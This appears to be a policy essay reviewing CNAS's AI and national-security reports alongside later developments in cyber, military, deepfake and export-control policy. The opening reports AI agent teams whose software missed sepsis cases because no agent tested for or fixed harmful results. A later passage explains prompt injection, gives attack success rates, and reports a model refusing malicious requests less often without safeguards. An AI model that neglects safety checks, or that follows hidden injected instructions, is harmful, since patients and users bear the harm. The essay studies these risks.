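With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The same model's team did only 3 points worse on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe on another.

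Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. The programmers kept to their own parts of the project, so teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Across the models, the gap was about 24 points, but it shrank to about 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. All the agents were Claude models, so teams of other models may behave differently.

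People can also misunderstand a system that works perfectly. Scharre and Horowitz cite the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016. They argue that in both cases the operators did not understand the automation's signals, and that observers tend to blame the person for what is a breakdown between person and machine. The risk is high in national security, where a system's designer, the official who approves it and the person who uses it are often different people.

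### Deliberate attacks

Adversaries can cause many of these failures on purpose. In data poisoning, they corrupt the data a system learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned to repeat racist language within a day of going on Twitter. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to fool a system that has already been trained. Researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle. An attacker may not need access to the system's code or training data, and could prepare camouflage long before any sensor scans the area. Scharre and Horowitz imagine a tank that a machine would identify as a school bus, or a school bus that it would identify as a tank.

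The equivalent for language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Developers have made this much harder. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for coding, where attacks that adapted to the model's defences succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. At the lower rate, an attacker who could try a thousand times would still expect about four successes.

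A model that resists hidden instructions may still obey a malicious user. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

### Using flawed systems anyway

Scharre and Horowitz expect governments to use AI before researchers have solved these problems. Under the heading "The Capability-Vulnerability Tradeoff", they compare AI with computers, which governments kept using after serious data breaches because they were too useful to give up.

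The prediction is reasonable, but it does not show that any particular use is justified. That depends on how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do and whether there is a safer way to do the job. A strike on a school bus cannot be undone the way a hacked file server can be restored from a backup. The US military already has a standard for such decisions, MIL-STD-882, which calls for removing hazards where possible, reducing the rest and setting thresholds for acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns in its subtitle of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" of weakened thresholds, which officials could help bring about if they treat the primer's prediction as permission.

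Scharre and Horowitz make one recommendation, that the government spend more on AI safety, but they don't name an amount or an agency. Research money could help with adversarial examples and explainability, but Knight Capital mainly needed a second technician and an automatic stop.

Since the primer was published, a stronger argument for public money has emerged, which is that testers need independence from the companies they evaluate. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A government could pay for testing and give the testers a legal right to publish what they find.

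## Weighing security uses and competition between states

To judge what rivals and criminals might do with AI, a policymaker needs the second and third CNAS reports as well as the primer.

### Cyber operations

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in 2016 in which programs attacked one another's software while patching their own. Those programs mostly followed hand-written rules, but CNAS expected machine learning to play a much larger part. Researchers had already trained neural networks to predict where a change to a file was most likely to expose a flaw, which is more efficient than making changes at random. The same technique can help defenders fix flaws or attackers break in.

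The second report also forecasts, without giving a date, that machine learning could give small organisations or even individuals cyber capabilities that normally require the resources of a state or a large company.

The best recent test of this is in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, no weakness planted for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), amounts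 that almost any criminal could afford.

But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a small group using the public version could not do. The network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The test is good evidence of what the best models can do, but weaker evidence that a small group could get them to do it.

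Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are more relevant to small groups. In 2025 they trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute warns that open-weight models may not match more recent jumps in capability.

In September 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, but nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match the record number of software patches (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The second article describes attackers combining cheap open models with software that security testers wrote for legitimate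 use. Criminals and state-sponsored groups both use one such tool, Artex.

The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. So the forecast is about half right so far. Small groups can now mount fast, persistent attacks at low cost, but a few companies' safeguards still mostly keep them from using the most advanced skills.

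### Military and intelligence uses

Project Maven, which Work founded when he was at the Pentagon, used neural networks to label objects in drone video so that analysts could review more of it. CNAS wrote that such software could point people to items of interest but could not understand the wider context. Maven has since grown well beyond video. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

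CNAS suggested applying the method behind AlphaGo Zero to jamming. One system would try to send a radio signal, another would try to block it, and both would improve by competing. This fits the primer's three conditions fairly well, since a message either arrives or doesn't and a simulator can provide endless practice. But an enemy's real equipment may not behave like the simulator.

CNAS's argument for AI in command and control is weaker. CNAS says that as battles speed up, people will be unable to keep pace, so commanders will need AI to process information and will let some machines act without waiting for approval. But battles would speed up partly because armies had adopted AI. A military might still have to adopt it if its enemy did so first, and CNAS does worry that people could lose control over the conduct of war.

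"Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know" predicted that intelligence agencies would use AI to translate recordings, flag unusual behaviour and link reports that an analyst might not connect. Facial recognition would make it harder to work undercover, while forged records could make an agent's cover story more convincing. The primer also said that AI was generally poor at reading comprehension, which is one of the most dated statements in the series.

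### Forged media

In July 2018, CNAS wrote that fake audio and video still looked and sounded wrong even to untrained people, but would probably fool them in less than five years, meaning before July 2023.

The prediction came true early for photographs of faces. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to tell real faces from artificial ones. The participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. People did better with voices. Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, found that listeners caught fake speech 73% of the time.

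The best-known video case came a little later, in early 2024, when an employee in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters who had faked his colleagues on a video call. The second report had predicted that this kind of deception would spread from e-mail to phone and video calls. Overall the forecast was good, and at most slightly early for video.

CNAS also worried that forgeries could make genuine recordings less credible. Richard Nixon kept enough support in the Senate to stay in office until the release of tapes that recorded him approving a cover-up. If convincing forgeries had been easy to make, he could have called the tapes fake.

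### Why the third report compares AI to electricity

The third report's argument begins with Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity. Horowitz cites Andrew Ng of Stanford, who called AI the new electricity in 2017. Unlike a missile, which does one job, electricity gave armies radio, radar and better detonators. If AI is like that, counting "AI weapons" is a poor way to tell who is ahead.

Military technology tends to spread faster when businesses want it too. Railways were useful to both armies and businesses, so they spread quickly and no country kept a lead for long. Stealth aircraft had only military uses and were hard to copy, which gave the United States an advantage for a generation. CNAS expected image recognition to spread quickly, because companies everywhere want it, and software for managing battles to spread more slowly.

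When many countries can get a technology, the advantage goes to those that use it best. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but had the world's best battleships, so its navy used carriers to launch planes that spotted targets for the battleships. The United States and Japan, which had less invested in battleships, used the carrier as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare.

Horowitz explains such cases with his adoption capacity theory. An innovation spreads more slowly when it costs more and when it forces a military to reorganise or threatens the status of its leading officers. Powerful countries can therefore fall behind even when they can afford the equipment.

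He didn't claim to know how this would turn out for AI. If civilian and military systems stayed similar, AI would spread fast and being first would matter little. If the best systems needed very expensive computing, rich countries would extend their lead. By 2026, both have partly happened. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but open-weight models have followed the leading ones within months. The analogy with electricity is therefore useful for thinking about adoption but less useful for supply, since almost any country can build a power station.

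### What national power in AI depends on

From this CNAS derives six possible elements of national power:

- **Data:** A country needs the right kind for the job. Phone records won't help a system learn to read satellite images.
- **Talent:** New PhDs could often earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year or more.
- **Compute:** Training takes far more computing power than running the finished system.
- **Organisations able to adopt AI:** People need training and a plan for using it.
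- **Public-private cooperation:** Companies lead the research, so governments need access to their work.
- **Willingness to act:** A country may limit some uses to protect privacy or other values.

The primer acknowledges that it was too early to know which elements would matter, and it doesn't rank them. In 2018 many people put data first. At CNAS's March briefing, Amir Husain of SparkCognition attributed the recent success of deep learning mainly to more data, and said China would gain from having millions of cameras in public places. US policy has since focused much more on compute, partly because a government can block chip shipments more easily than data collection.

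Scharre later shortened the list to data, compute, talent and institutions in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Cooperation with companies is still a separate problem, though. In June 2018, weeks before the third report came out, Google told its staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, after thousands of them had protested.

### China

The third report has case studies of China, India and Russia, and the one on China is the longest. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI and build an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030. More than 15 government bodies were to carry it out. The state also assigned fields to companies: self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek.

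CNAS says these companies were ahead of the government. Baidu opened its deep learning institute in 2013, four years before the plan. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 and US government reports on AI later that year alarmed Chinese officials. The military then began to plan for "intelligentization", meaning the use of AI throughout its forces, and hoped to overtake the United States by adopting it sooner. It could draw on civilian research through a national policy of military-civil fusion.

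This is a good account of what China wanted, but most of the evidence is plans, speeches and budgets. By the third report's own reasoning, the important question was whether Chinese officers and officials would use AI well, and nobody could know that in 2018. The account does acknowledge that the results "remain to be seen".

### Is it a race?

Before the series came out, Work and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had both compared AI with the space race. The comparison supports their case for a national effort. In CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020), Work still said he wanted America to win "the AI technology race".

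The third report's authors use the comparison but note two differences. Only two countries could compete in space, while many countries and companies compete in AI, and companies will build most of the technology anyway because they can sell it. (They also get the history wrong, by dating the first Soviet launch of a person into space to 1958. Sputnik, which carried nobody, went up in 1957 and Yuri Gagarin in 1961.)

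A bigger difference is that the race to the moon had a finish line, while AI has no obvious one. If adoption matters more than invention, the country that develops a capability first may not benefit most from it, as happened to Britain with the aircraft carrier.

CNAS also warns of a race to the bottom in safety. Suppose two rivals each need six months to test a new system. If both test, neither falls behind. But either can get ahead by skipping the tests, and each fears that the other will, so both may skip them. Neither then gains a lead, and both have less reliable systems.

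Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes rivals more fearful and less willing to cooperate. In *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), Kania, who co-wrote the third report, had objected to the narrower phrase "arms race", partly because AI is not a weapon.

Scharre later agreed that the phrase "arms race" did not fit. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he pointed out that scholars use it for unusually fast growth in military spending between rivals, and that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. He kept the series' warning about safety because he still thought the competition could speed up war, weaken human control and lead militaries to cut corners on testing.

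The label has survived anyway, and it has defenders. Kara Frederick, who co-wrote the second report, welcomed President Trump's 2019 order on AI partly because it put AI within "the great power contest where it belongs", according to CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019). Race language probably helps to get attention and money, but it is a poor guide to how much testing a system needs.

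### The eleven recommendations

The third report's recommendations fall into four groups:

- **Direction and money:** a national strategy, an updated research plan and more funding for security research that companies won't pay for
- **Government use:** faster purchasing, safety testing and a programme to track AI progress around the world
- **People and data:** education, immigration and rules on data
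- **Other countries:** protection of US technology, and international norms

Most of the primer's recommendations have no budget or deadline. The US government later did much of what it recommends, but many other people were calling for the same things, so the timing alone can't show that CNAS caused any of it.

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in its defence act for 2019, which the president signed on 13 August 2018, less than three weeks after the third report came out. The timing is weak evidence that the report led to the commission. Representative Elise Stefanik had already introduced a bill for such a commission, as the report itself mentions, and the House approved the final text of the act the day after the report's release.

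President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019. Robert Work welcomed the order but said the government's efforts were still "separate and distinct actions" rather than a plan. Paul Scharre warned against paying for AI research by cutting other science.

CNAS then wrote its own blueprint, *The American AI Century* (2019), whose 25 recommendations are much more specific than the 2018 list. It proposed raising federal spending on AI research to $25 billion a year by 2025, about five times its figure of roughly $5 billion for 2020. It also proposed removing the cap on H-1B work visas for people with advanced degrees and offering green cards to foreign AI students who agreed to work in the United States for ten years.

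The evidence of contact is better here. Work was vice chair of the Commission, and in January 2020 he described "a lot of interaction" between the Commission, Scharre's team and the White House. That contact makes some influence likely, but it doesn't connect a particular decision to a particular report. The Commission published its final report in March 2021. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins *Winning the Race*, may be the closest thing to the national plan Work wanted.

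The third report called for limits on exports of sensitive technology and for reform of the committee that reviews foreign investment. Congress was again already acting, since the same defence act contained that reform. In 2019 CNAS proposed something more precise, that the US and its allies jointly control exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Since 2018, US officials had been pressing the Dutch government to block one such sale. Washington imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules in 2023.

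Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule goes well beyond the 2018 proposal, which was about exports. It also fits the third report's view of compute as a source of power, but this doesn't prove that the report influenced it.

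CNAS wanted "red teams", people who try to make a system fail, to test AI tools before the government deployed them. Safety and ethics were a major part of the Pentagon's 2019 AI strategy. Scharre praised this but warned that the strategy could not work without enough money. The Zero Energy test loosely descends from the red-team idea, but it measures what a model can do to somebody else's network. It does not measure whether an enemy can fool the model, which an agency buying it also needs to know.

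The series recommended that the United States take the lead on international norms, together with like-minded allies. In February 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have since endorsed. Horowitz was at the Pentagon by then and promoted the declaration in public. If the series' ideas reached policy, this is one of the more plausible routes, though they would have done so through his job and not necessarily through anything he had written for CNAS.

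Binding rules have been much harder to get. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, and the governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, so it did little to provide the leadership CNAS had hoped for on this question.
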